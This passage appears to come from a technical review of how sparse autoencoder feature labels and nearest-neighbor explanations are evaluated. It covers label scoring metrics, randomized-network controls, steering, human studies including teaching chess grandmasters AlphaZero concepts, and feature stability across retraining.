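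The requirements removed about half the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest, so the remaining features may not be equally typical, which weakens the comparison between sizes. Rare features and those that need a long context were the most likely to be removed.

A feature's similarity to its nearest neighbor is a very poor predictor of low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between a feature's sensitivity and the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the closest other one.

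### Trying to break a label

New texts that resemble a feature's top examples may share an accidental property with them. If every example for a feature labelled "reasoning" contains the word "therefore", new texts modelled on those examples will probably contain it too. Testing whether the feature responds to reasoning or to the word requires texts that have one without the other.

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on features that supposedly represent reasoning. They found these features with a common method, comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary web text. They took the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

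They then found the words and short phrases on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary text, for example by adding three at the start, spreading them through the text or replacing other words with them. A feature that represents reasoning should respond little, since the text still contains no reasoning. But depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became more active.

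This range includes small effects, because the researchers counted any statistically significant increase of at least 0.2 standard deviations. At 0.2, the activations with and without the inserted words still largely overlap. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting words and kept the strongest result, which made them more likely to find an effect. In the 14 combinations that the paper reports in most detail, the share of features with a large increase (at least 0.8 standard deviations) ranged from 23% to 66%.

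For each feature that did not respond to inserted words, a language model generated a hypothesis about what the feature detected and wrote two kinds of counterexamples. The first were ordinary texts in a similar style, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay", and they had to activate the feature at more than half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. The second were paraphrases of the feature's top examples that kept the reasoning but changed the wording, and they had to bring the activation below a twentieth of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested this way met the researchers' definition of a reasoning feature.

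This is strong evidence against labels that describe a feature as tracking reasoning in general. It doesn't show how often the labels fail on ordinary text, because the model was searching for exceptions. The study also didn't run the same search on features with well-established meanings, so it's unclear how many of those labels would hold up. The paper notes that a network could also represent reasoning across many features together.

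Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on how SAEs work. The penalty on total activation favors a fixed cue over a behavior that varies from text to text. In their simplified model, the dictionary's directions are perpendicular and the SAE minimizes

$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $h$ is the representation, the columns of $W$ are the directions, and $z$ holds the activations. The solution takes the representation's component along each direction, shrinks it by $\lambda/2$, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. Suppose $\lambda/2$ is 0.2, and a word such as "wait" contributes a component of 1 along one direction. The SAE keeps 0.8 of it. Suppose the rest of the reasoning also has a total length of 1 but is spread evenly over 100 directions. Each component is then only 0.1, so the SAE discards all of them. Real SAEs learn their directions and are more complicated,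 but the example shows how a feature could respond to the cue while the dictionary loses the rest.

The choice of texts that *shouldn't* activate a feature also affects the result. Suppose a feature responds only to tennis, but its label is "sport". If a test uses 50 texts about tennis and 50 random texts, one of them about football, the label sorts 99 of the 100 correctly. If the other 50 texts are all about football, it sorts only 50 correctly. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, proposed a test that uses non-activating sentences similar to the activating ones. They report that existing labels tend to be too broad and that their test exposes biases in existing methods. Their own method builds each label from several components, so that it can cover a feature with more than one meaning, and revises the labels repeatedly.

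### Which scores catch a bad label

Many papers rate a label with a single number. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 such measures detect obvious errors. It illustrates the problem with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets. The paper calls specificity "recall" and sensitivity "precision". The overlap is the Jaccard score.

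| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Reading only the top examples amounts to checking specificity, so it can't reveal that a label is too broad, such as "animal" for a concept that is really "pet". Checking sensitivity alone would miss the opposite error of labeling that concept "dog".

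The researchers turned this into two tests, using neurons and concepts with known labels for each input. In one, they randomly deleted half of the positive labels, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the other, they added false positive labels at random until the concept seemed twice as common, which imitates a label that is too broad. A useful measure's score should fall in both tests. Five of the 18 measures passed reliably: correlation, cosine similarity between the lists of activations and labels, the overlap score, and two measures that combine specificity and sensitivity, F1 and AUPRC. The researchers have some doubts about cosine similarity, because a neuron's average activation strongly affects it.

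A good measure can become unreliable because of how researchers choose inputs. When the label became too broad, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons with random inputs, but for only 60% when half the inputs came from the top activations. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues used this kind of sampling with a similar rank-based correlation, which did about as badly.

The main cause is that most concepts are rare. A common test shows a language model equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts and asks it to separate them using the label. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million texts, and its label fits those 1,000 and another 1,000 on which the feature is inactive. The label's precision is only 50%, but its expected score on the test is 99.95%, because it's right about all the activating texts and 99.9% of the others.

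Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that a measure is good. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each measure ranked correct labels above wrong ones for neurons whose function was known. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, while specificity alone scored 0.67.

Careful labels can also score poorly. Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed 50 automatic labels from Delphi, a widely used labelling program, and judged that 19 had failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the model's output, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read. Interpretability researchers then used prompt tests and steering to write better labels for 27 features. When a language model used the labels to predict which texts would activate each feature, it was right 58% of the time with the researchers' labels and 85% with Delphi's.

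For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%, while the researchers' label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications led the scoring model to make errors. They also suggest that many features have no simple meaning that a short label could express. The sample was small, and the team used its own criteria to judge its labels better. Still, a program that adjusts labels to raise this score could drop correct details, as the team's AI agent tended to do.

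### Scores without a trained network or a learned dictionary

A high label score might come from regularities in language rather than anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the original and randomized models, had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and tested how well a language model could use the labels to tell correctly marked activating words from wrongly marked ones.

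The trained and randomized versions had similar scores in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the randomized versions scored lower in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model, so the similarity does not appear at every scale.

Features of a random network can have accurate labels because the network still gives the same word similar representations whenever it appears. An SAE can therefore find a feature for that word, and a label naming the word will be correct. In another control, the researchers destroyed this consistency by giving the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared. The scores fell to nearly chance level, so they do reflect something real about the features.

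Features in the trained and randomized models differed in a way that the label scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, with zero meaning that a feature fires on only one word. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the randomized models, features mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. An analyst could compare the entropy of a trained model's features with that of a randomized copy, although a feature can also fire on many words without having a coherent meaning.

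Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted what the SAE could learn. In the main comparison, the average label score was 0.87 for a dictionary that had to stay close to random directions and 0.90 for an ordinary one. The restricted SAE could still learn a lot, so the small difference is not strong evidence that learned directions hardly matter.

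Each of its decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. That is very high, since random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have similarities of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when each feature fires, which is all that label scores depend on.

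A stricter control for labels fixes the encoder's directions at random values, so the SAE can learn only the activation thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of this SAE's features still scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. This fits the earlier finding that random directions can have coherent top examples, but the ordinary SAE did much better, with an average score of 0.90.

The version with completely fixed decoder directions matters more for nearest neighbors, because the similarity between two of its decoder directions has nothing to do with what their features respond to. A list of neighbors would be meaningless. Yet in one comparison, the single best feature for recognizing a concept, such as the topic of a news article, was as accurate in this SAE as in the ordinary one (0.70 in both). So this kind of test can't show whether a feature's neighbors are informative.

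Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. Three of four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones, while accounting for 71% of the variance. The fourth found 43%. Packing 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions makes them hard to recover, so the exact percentages may not apply to language models. Still, the results show that an SAE can reconstruct its data well while missing most of the underlying concepts.

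Even with these controls, a high label score shows that the label helps separate texts that activate a feature from other texts, which are usually quite different. It doesn't show that the feature fires whenever the concept is present, since the usual tests barely penalize labels that are too broad. It also doesn't show that the network learned the concept in training or that the feature's direction has any special role. To support those claims, a researcher would need to show that the real network and SAE clearly outperform randomized versions on a test that can distinguish them.

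### Labels and the effects of steering

A label can also fit a feature's inputs but not its effect on the output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested how label scores relate to steering scores in 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they averaged both scores over 100 labelled features.

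To get the steering score, they amplified a feature while the model answered an instruction. A language model then rated the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the labelled concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The score combines these ratings so that a zero on any one of them gives zero overall:

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

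The researchers compared the two rankings of SAEs with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that the rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. The correlation was 0.298, so the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was strongest among SAEs with few active features per token and disappeared or reversed among some of those with many.

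Steering worked poorly overall, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2 for the three models. Many features may have had little effect on the output, so the researchers selected features that, when amplified, greatly changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. This raised the averages to between 0.29 and 0.40, but the correlation with label scores fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

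The study is good evidence that choosing the SAE with the best label scores is a weak way to find one that steers well. It provides less evidence about individual labels, because each SAE contributed only two averages. Noise could also hide part of the relation between label scores and steering. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the collection of tests from which Wang and colleagues took their label score. Chanin recommends dropping two other tests in the collection and reports that the remaining ones are noisier than expected when repeated on the same SAE. The correlation may be lower after selection partly because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of features from each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

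Steering that is too strong can also give misleading results. In the study of reasoning features, Ma, Liang and colleagues added three top features at twice their maximum activation while the model answered hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% for one feature and to 20.2% for another, though they describe the changes as minimal or slightly harmful. Guessing on these four-choice questions would give 25%, so the steering probably disrupted the model's answers in general, and we can learn little from this result about whether the features take part in reasoning.

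Since input-based labels predict effects poorly, some researchers write labels from the effects themselves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found the feature for phrases such as "trade war", tried two ways. In the first, they amplified the feature and recorded which tokens became more likely. In the second, they ranked the vocabulary by the dot product between each token's unembedding vector and the feature's decoder direction, and gave the top tokens to a language model to describe.

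The second method is a nearest-neighbor explanation too, but it ranks tokens by dot product, so it avoids the ambiguity in cosine similarity described earlier. The order of the tokens stays the same if the network compensates for an invertible map $M$, or if we add the same vector to every unembedding vector. The list therefore depends less on arbitrary choices than a list of similar decoder directions does. It still doesn't account for what later layers do to the feature's contribution, so it is more trustworthy for features near the end of the network.

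A related measure, the output score, checks whether a feature promotes the tokens on such a list. Wang and colleagues describe it as comparing the tokens' probability and rank before and after amplifying the feature. Selecting features with high output scores raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.13 to 0.23, so the lists contain useful information about the features' effects.

Labels that describe a feature's effect on the output can score poorly when tested on which inputs activate the feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimated that effects describe about 15% of the features they examined better than inputs do. They labeled one of these features as anticipating a next token related to applications. That label scored 55% at predicting which texts activate the feature, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. This test did not measure how well either label predicts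 the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels on both inputs and outputs. They found that labels based on effects predicted a feature's influence on the output better than labels based on inputs, and that combining the two gave the best results on both tests.

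## Studies with people: what readers learn from examples

Language models wrote and scored most of the labels in those tests. But people are the usual readers of neighborhood explanations, and a smaller group of studies measured what they learn. In most of these studies, people see examples for a unit and then predict how it responds to something new.

### Choosing between two photographs

Researchers who study image networks often explain a unit with synthetic images. A program starts from random noise and keeps adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Supporters argued that these images isolate what causes the activation, whereas a photograph also shows whatever else was in the scene.

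Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared two kinds of explanation for channels in the image classifier GoogLeNet: synthetic images and ordinary photographs that strongly activated them. A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

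In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than beginners. When participants saw only one top-activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for a photograph and about 64% for a synthetic image.

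Photographs therefore worked better than the method designed to improve on them. But the researchers wanted an upper limit on how much the examples could help, so they made the task as easy as possible, taking the two new photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range.

Choosing between such extremes is much easier than describing what a unit detects. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' snouts, and the choice is between a photograph of a terrier and one of a parking lot. Someone who thinks the channel detects dogs, animals or brown fur will choose correctly, and so will someone who picks the photograph that looks more like the examples. To describe the channel, a reader would have to decide whether it detects snouts, dogs, animals or brown fur. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants found the right image.

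### Predicting the effect of a change

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which a rough idea of the topic helps less. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants chose the copy that would still activate the channel more. If the channel responds to snouts, for example, a patch over a dog's tail should reduce the activation less than one over its face.

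The study involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. Workers who saw no examples were right 60% of the time, and those who saw examples were right 66% to 68% of the time. Synthetic images, photographs and a mixture of the two all gave similar results. The two researchers, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers.

People can beat 50% without examples because channels often respond to the main object in a picture. Always choosing the copy in which that object was less covered was correct 63% of the time. The examples therefore added little to this strategy, even though the researchers placed the two patches where they lowered the activation most and least. One limitation is that all patches had the same size and shape, so some may have covered several possible causes at once.

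### Larger networks and less extreme images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested nine networks, again using the choice between two photographs. Larger networks might be easier to explain, since they have more units and less need to store several concepts in each. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these passed all the quality checks.

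Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for all nine networks. Neither larger networks nor more training data improved it, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. These networks are small by current standards, and the study covered individual units, so the result may not apply to SAE features.

The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by keeping the same examples but choosing less extreme photographs for the question. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more than 99% of images did. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. Units that were easy in the original task were not necessarily easy in the harder one.

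In a collection of a million images, 10,000 lie above the 99th percentile of a unit's activation. Nine top examples are a tiny part of even this group, and people who had studied them often couldn't recognize a more typical strong activation. The very top images might show a separate behavior of the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. This makes a separate behavior less likely but doesn't rule it out, because what a unit responds to can change gradually with activation strength.

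### Teaching chess grandmasters

In these studies, participants could usually name what the examples had in common. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used examples to teach concepts that may have no name. They took the concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

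AlphaZero explores possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one and looked for a direction $v$ that separates them:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the network's representation after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^-$ is the same for the worse one. The preferred continuation must score at least as high on $v$ at every step. Minimizing $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the entries' absolute values, pushes most entries to zero. (As written, a vector of zeros would also qualify, so the method needs some extra condition, such as a minimum gap between the scores.)

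Most directions found this way were of no use for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Can another AI learn it?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. To count as teachable, a concept had to help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
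- **Is it new to people?** They kept a direction only if representations of AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than representations of human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. The puzzles were prototypes, meaning positions in which AlphaZero's preferred continuation scored higher on the concept's direction than a worse one did. The players then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a label. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a later version of the paper, give the number of puzzles on which each player chose AlphaZero's move:

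| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

One concept would have been hard to label. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to that same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king and made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. Another puzzle for the same concept involved advancing a pawn in front of White's own king. The researchers admit that it isn't clear what unites these positions. Even so, the grandmaster who studied the concept improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4.

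This is the best evidence so far that examples can convey a concept that has no name, but it is limited, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, the usual standard error across the 13 concepts would be at least 0.3, which would make the gain less than three times its standard error instead of seven times.

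The study also had no comparison group of players. The researchers could compare the concept's positions with random ones when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The players may therefore have learned a general habit of looking for surprising moves instead of the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for elite players, who look for such moves anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier. But the scores may understate learning, because players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

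### Finding the odd one out

If people can learn from examples alone, a test of interpretability may not need a label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) call a feature interpretable if a reader can distinguish texts that activate it from texts that don't. This definition avoids penalizing a feature for a badly written label.

In their test, a reader sees five short texts. Four activate the feature and have the activating words marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has random words marked. The reader has to find the intruder, which guessing would do 20% of the time. For 105 features of a small language model, human readers were right 64% of the time, and 78% when the four texts came from the top tenth of activations. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

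These figures are hard to compare with the image studies because the chance levels differ. A simple correction assumes that readers either know the answer or guess at random. If $p$ is their accuracy and $c$ is the chance level, the share of questions on which they know the answer is

$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

| Task | Chance | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between extreme photographs, with photographs as examples (Borowski and colleagues) | 50% | 92% | 84% |
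| The same, with synthetic images as examples | 50% | 82% | 64% |
| Predict the effect of a patch, without examples (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| The same, with examples | 50% | 66–68% | 32–36% |
| Find the intruder, all activation levels (Paulo and Belrose) | 20% | 64% | 55% |
| Find the intruder, top tenth of activations | 20% | 78% | 73% |

The tasks used different units and readers, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Still, the corrected scores are high when a general impression of the topic is enough and low when readers must identify the part of an image that matters. The intruder test is closer to the easy tasks because its intruders are usually about an unrelated topic. A reader who mistook a tennis feature for one about sport in general would usually still pass.

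Paulo and Belrose also used the test to compare strong and weak activations. All five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth of the feature's activation range. When one weak activation was mixed with four of the strongest, a language model identified it 51% of the time. If a feature had one meaning and was simply on or off, the model could only have guessed, and would have been right about 20% of the time. For many features, then, weak activations differ noticeably from the top examples.

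### Can language models replace human readers?

On the intruder test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's scores. Three other large models had correlations of 0.76 to 0.80. The small model Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.52 and found the intruder 27% of the time. People mostly did better than the language models, so a low score from a model may underestimate how clear a feature is to a person.

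The human evidence is thin, however. The readers were the paper's two authors, and they answered only 10 to 20 questions for most features. With 15 questions, a feature's score could easily be off by 12 percentage points by chance. The correlation between the two readers was 0.87, but they compared only 40 features, with three to five questions on each.

Leaving out the label did not clearly bring scores closer to human judgment. In a comparison of methods, a language model's intruder scores correlated at 0.75 with the human scores. A test in which the model used a written label to check marked words did about as well, at 0.77. Another label-based test, in which the model judged only whether a text activated the feature anywhere, reached 0.48. Much of the difference in these correlations may therefore come from whether the test marks particular words.

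Scores that don't involve a reader are a poor substitute for studies with people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied SAEs for image networks. They had a language model explain each feature from captions of small image regions, then predict the feature's activations on other images. They checked the resulting score in a user study and compared it with common measures, including how accurately the SAE rebuilds representations and how similar its decoder directions are to each other. The common measures did not correlate with the new score or with one another. One of them, the similarity of a feature's activating images, had also passed a test with people in earlier work. Two measures can therefore both be supported by human judgments and still disagree about which SAEs are interpretable.

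### Extending a pattern and finding what the model uses

All these studies test whether readers can extend a pattern to new cases, which a reader can do without knowing what the model computes. Suppose a unit responds to open water, and its top photographs all show boats at sea. A reader who concludes that the unit responds to boats will choose correctly whenever the new photographs also show boats at sea. Covering the boat would reveal the mistake, because the unit would stay active. Among the image studies, only the one with patches included this kind of test, and the examples helped least in that study.

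A clear pattern is also weak evidence that the network uses the unit, because random directions in the BERT study had clear patterns too. Readers could probably pass an intruder test on many random directions, although Paulo and Belrose did not try this.

The chess study comes closer, because players had to find the move AlphaZero actually chose. But a player can predict that move even if the extracted direction didn't cause AlphaZero to choose it. To test for a causal link, Schut and colleagues moved AlphaZero's representations along the directions for known strategic themes, and it then solved more puzzles on those themes. They don't report this test for the new concepts they taught to the grandmasters.

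## Comparisons of separately trained models: do neighbor lists and concept graphs stay the same?

The people in those studies saw examples from a single trained model. Training starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same data produces different vectors and may produce different neighbor lists. Yao and colleagues asked for evidence that the geometry recurs across runs. Researchers collected such evidence for word vectors in 2018 and later for SAEs.

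### Word vectors retrained on the same text

Word2Vec and similar methods learn each word's vector from the words that appear around it. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured how many of a word's neighbors survive retraining. If $N_A(w)$ and $N_B(w)$ are the ten nearest neighbors of word $w$ in two models, ranked by cosine similarity, then

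$$\text{stability}(w) = \frac{|N_A(w) \cap N_B(w)|}{10}$$

With more than two models, they average the overlap between neighbor lists over all pairs. In one example, they trained Word2Vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, each time from different random starting values. For the word "international", the three pairs of lists shared three, four and five words, an average of four, so its stability was 40%. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists.

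This overlap is far greater than chance would produce. The articles contain 10,508 different words, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.01 words on average. But retraining the model would replace about six of the ten words in a list.

Stability was lowest for rare words and highest for common ones, and it varied greatly among words of medium frequency. Even words that occurred 100 to 200 times often had unstable neighbors. The overlap was about the same for lists of 100 neighbors as for lists of ten. Wendlandt and colleagues also used a linear model to predict stability for 2,521 words from properties of the word, the text and the training method. The model explained only 30% of the variation, so an analyst can't easily tell which lists to trust without retraining.

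Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, examined how much the training text contributes to differences between models' neighbor lists. They trained models with four methods on six collections of court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts. In one condition they kept the documents and their order fixed, in another they shuffled the order, and in a third they drew the same number of documents at random, allowing repeats. Such a draw leaves out about 37% of the documents and includes others more than once.

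A word's neighbors depended heavily on which documents were sampled. Sometimes two top-ten lists for the same word had no words in common. The lists varied more when the collection was small or the documents were long, probably because some words, such as a defendant's name in a court opinion, occur many times in one document and hardly anywhere else. Leaving out that opinion removes nearly all the evidence about the name.

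Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging cosine similarities over many such draws, which gave stable results in every case they tested. This suits researchers who study the language of a collection, but it is less useful for explaining one particular network because the average doesn't describe the geometry of any single model.

### How many SAE features recur

An analyst can keep the language model fixed and retrain only the SAE's dictionary, so any difference between the features comes from the SAE and not from the model.

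Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting values. Each SAE had about 33,000 features in no particular order, so the researchers matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one across the two SAEs so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible.

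They did this once with the encoder directions, which help determine when a feature fires, and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar, so a slightly different cutoff would probably not change these figures much.

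Additional runs found more of the missing features, but slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. These features tended to have worse labels, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. A good label therefore doesn't show that another run would have found the same feature.

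The percentages depend on the SAE. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features or letting more of them be active at once reduced it. SAEs that penalize total activation overlapped more than SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest activations. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with the activation penalty found that more than 90% of features recurred.

Paulo and Belrose did not compare neighbor lists, but their results suggest how much of a list might recur. If a feature's neighbors recur as often as other features do, about four of its ten neighbors in the Pythia SAE would have counterparts in the second SAE. A link in a concept graph can recur only if both of its features do. If features recur independently, both would recur for $0.42^2$, or 18%, of links in the Pythia SAE and 9% in the Llama SAE. The true share could be higher, because related features may tend to recur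 together, or lower, because two features can both recur without being close to each other in the second SAE.

### Why larger dictionaries have different features

Changing the dictionary size alters the features more systematically. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from larger SAEs for GPT-2 into smaller ones, one at a time. If a feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE, adding it usually made the reconstruction more accurate, because the smaller SAE had been missing that information. Adding a feature above 0.7 usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then included the same information twice, but such features could replace the ones they resembled.

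Some of these replacements are narrower versions of an old feature. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Other replacements combine several old features. If a network represents three colors and three shapes, a dictionary of six features can describe any colored shape with two active features, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can include every combination and describe the same shape with one active feature, "blue square". SAE training rewards using few active features, so it favors the nine combinations when the dictionary is large enough.

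This changes which features are close. Let $b$, $s$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for blue, square and circle. In the small dictionary, every pair of features has a cosine similarity of 0. In the large one, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a similarity of

$$\frac{(b+s)\cdot(b+c)}{\|b+s\|\,\|b+c\|} = \frac{1}{2}$$

"Blue square" now has four neighbors at 0.5, the other two blue shapes and the other two squares, although the network hasn't changed. To look for such combinations in real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

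A concept may also need several features for a geometric reason. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature in a standard SAE fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. One feature can therefore pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from all others. If other concepts surround it, picking it out takes several features together. The paper's proofs show when suitable features can exist, but not that training will find them.

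*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compares by hand 22 published safety-relevant features from Claude 3 Sonnet's 1-million-feature dictionary with the list for the 34-million-feature dictionary. Seven of them, including one for biological weapons, have a related feature on that list. The other 15, including features for phishing, spying and betrayal, do not. The critique concludes that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features.

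One commenter objected that the published lists were not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that at least some of the missing features could be found in the larger dictionary. The critic agreed this was plausible. The tally also relied on feature descriptions, and some matches were loose, such as pairing "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" with a feature about people deceiving others. The tally therefore can't establish how many features recurred.

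Even in the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a similar gap for San Francisco, where a dictionary had features for some neighborhoods but the model also had information about individual coffee shops. The nearest neighbor of a borough or neighborhood feature is therefore only the nearest feature in the dictionary.

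### Common features persist, but their links can disappear

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about SAEs. They assume a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic concepts, each with its own direction. They prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of these concepts, starting with the most common. The proof guarantees recovery of only a small fraction, although dictionaries recovered far more in simulations.

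The researchers tested the theory on two models that turn texts into vectors, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 features had a close match in all five larger dictionaries. Sparse autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For comparison, at most 15% of the directions of greatest variance matched across collections.

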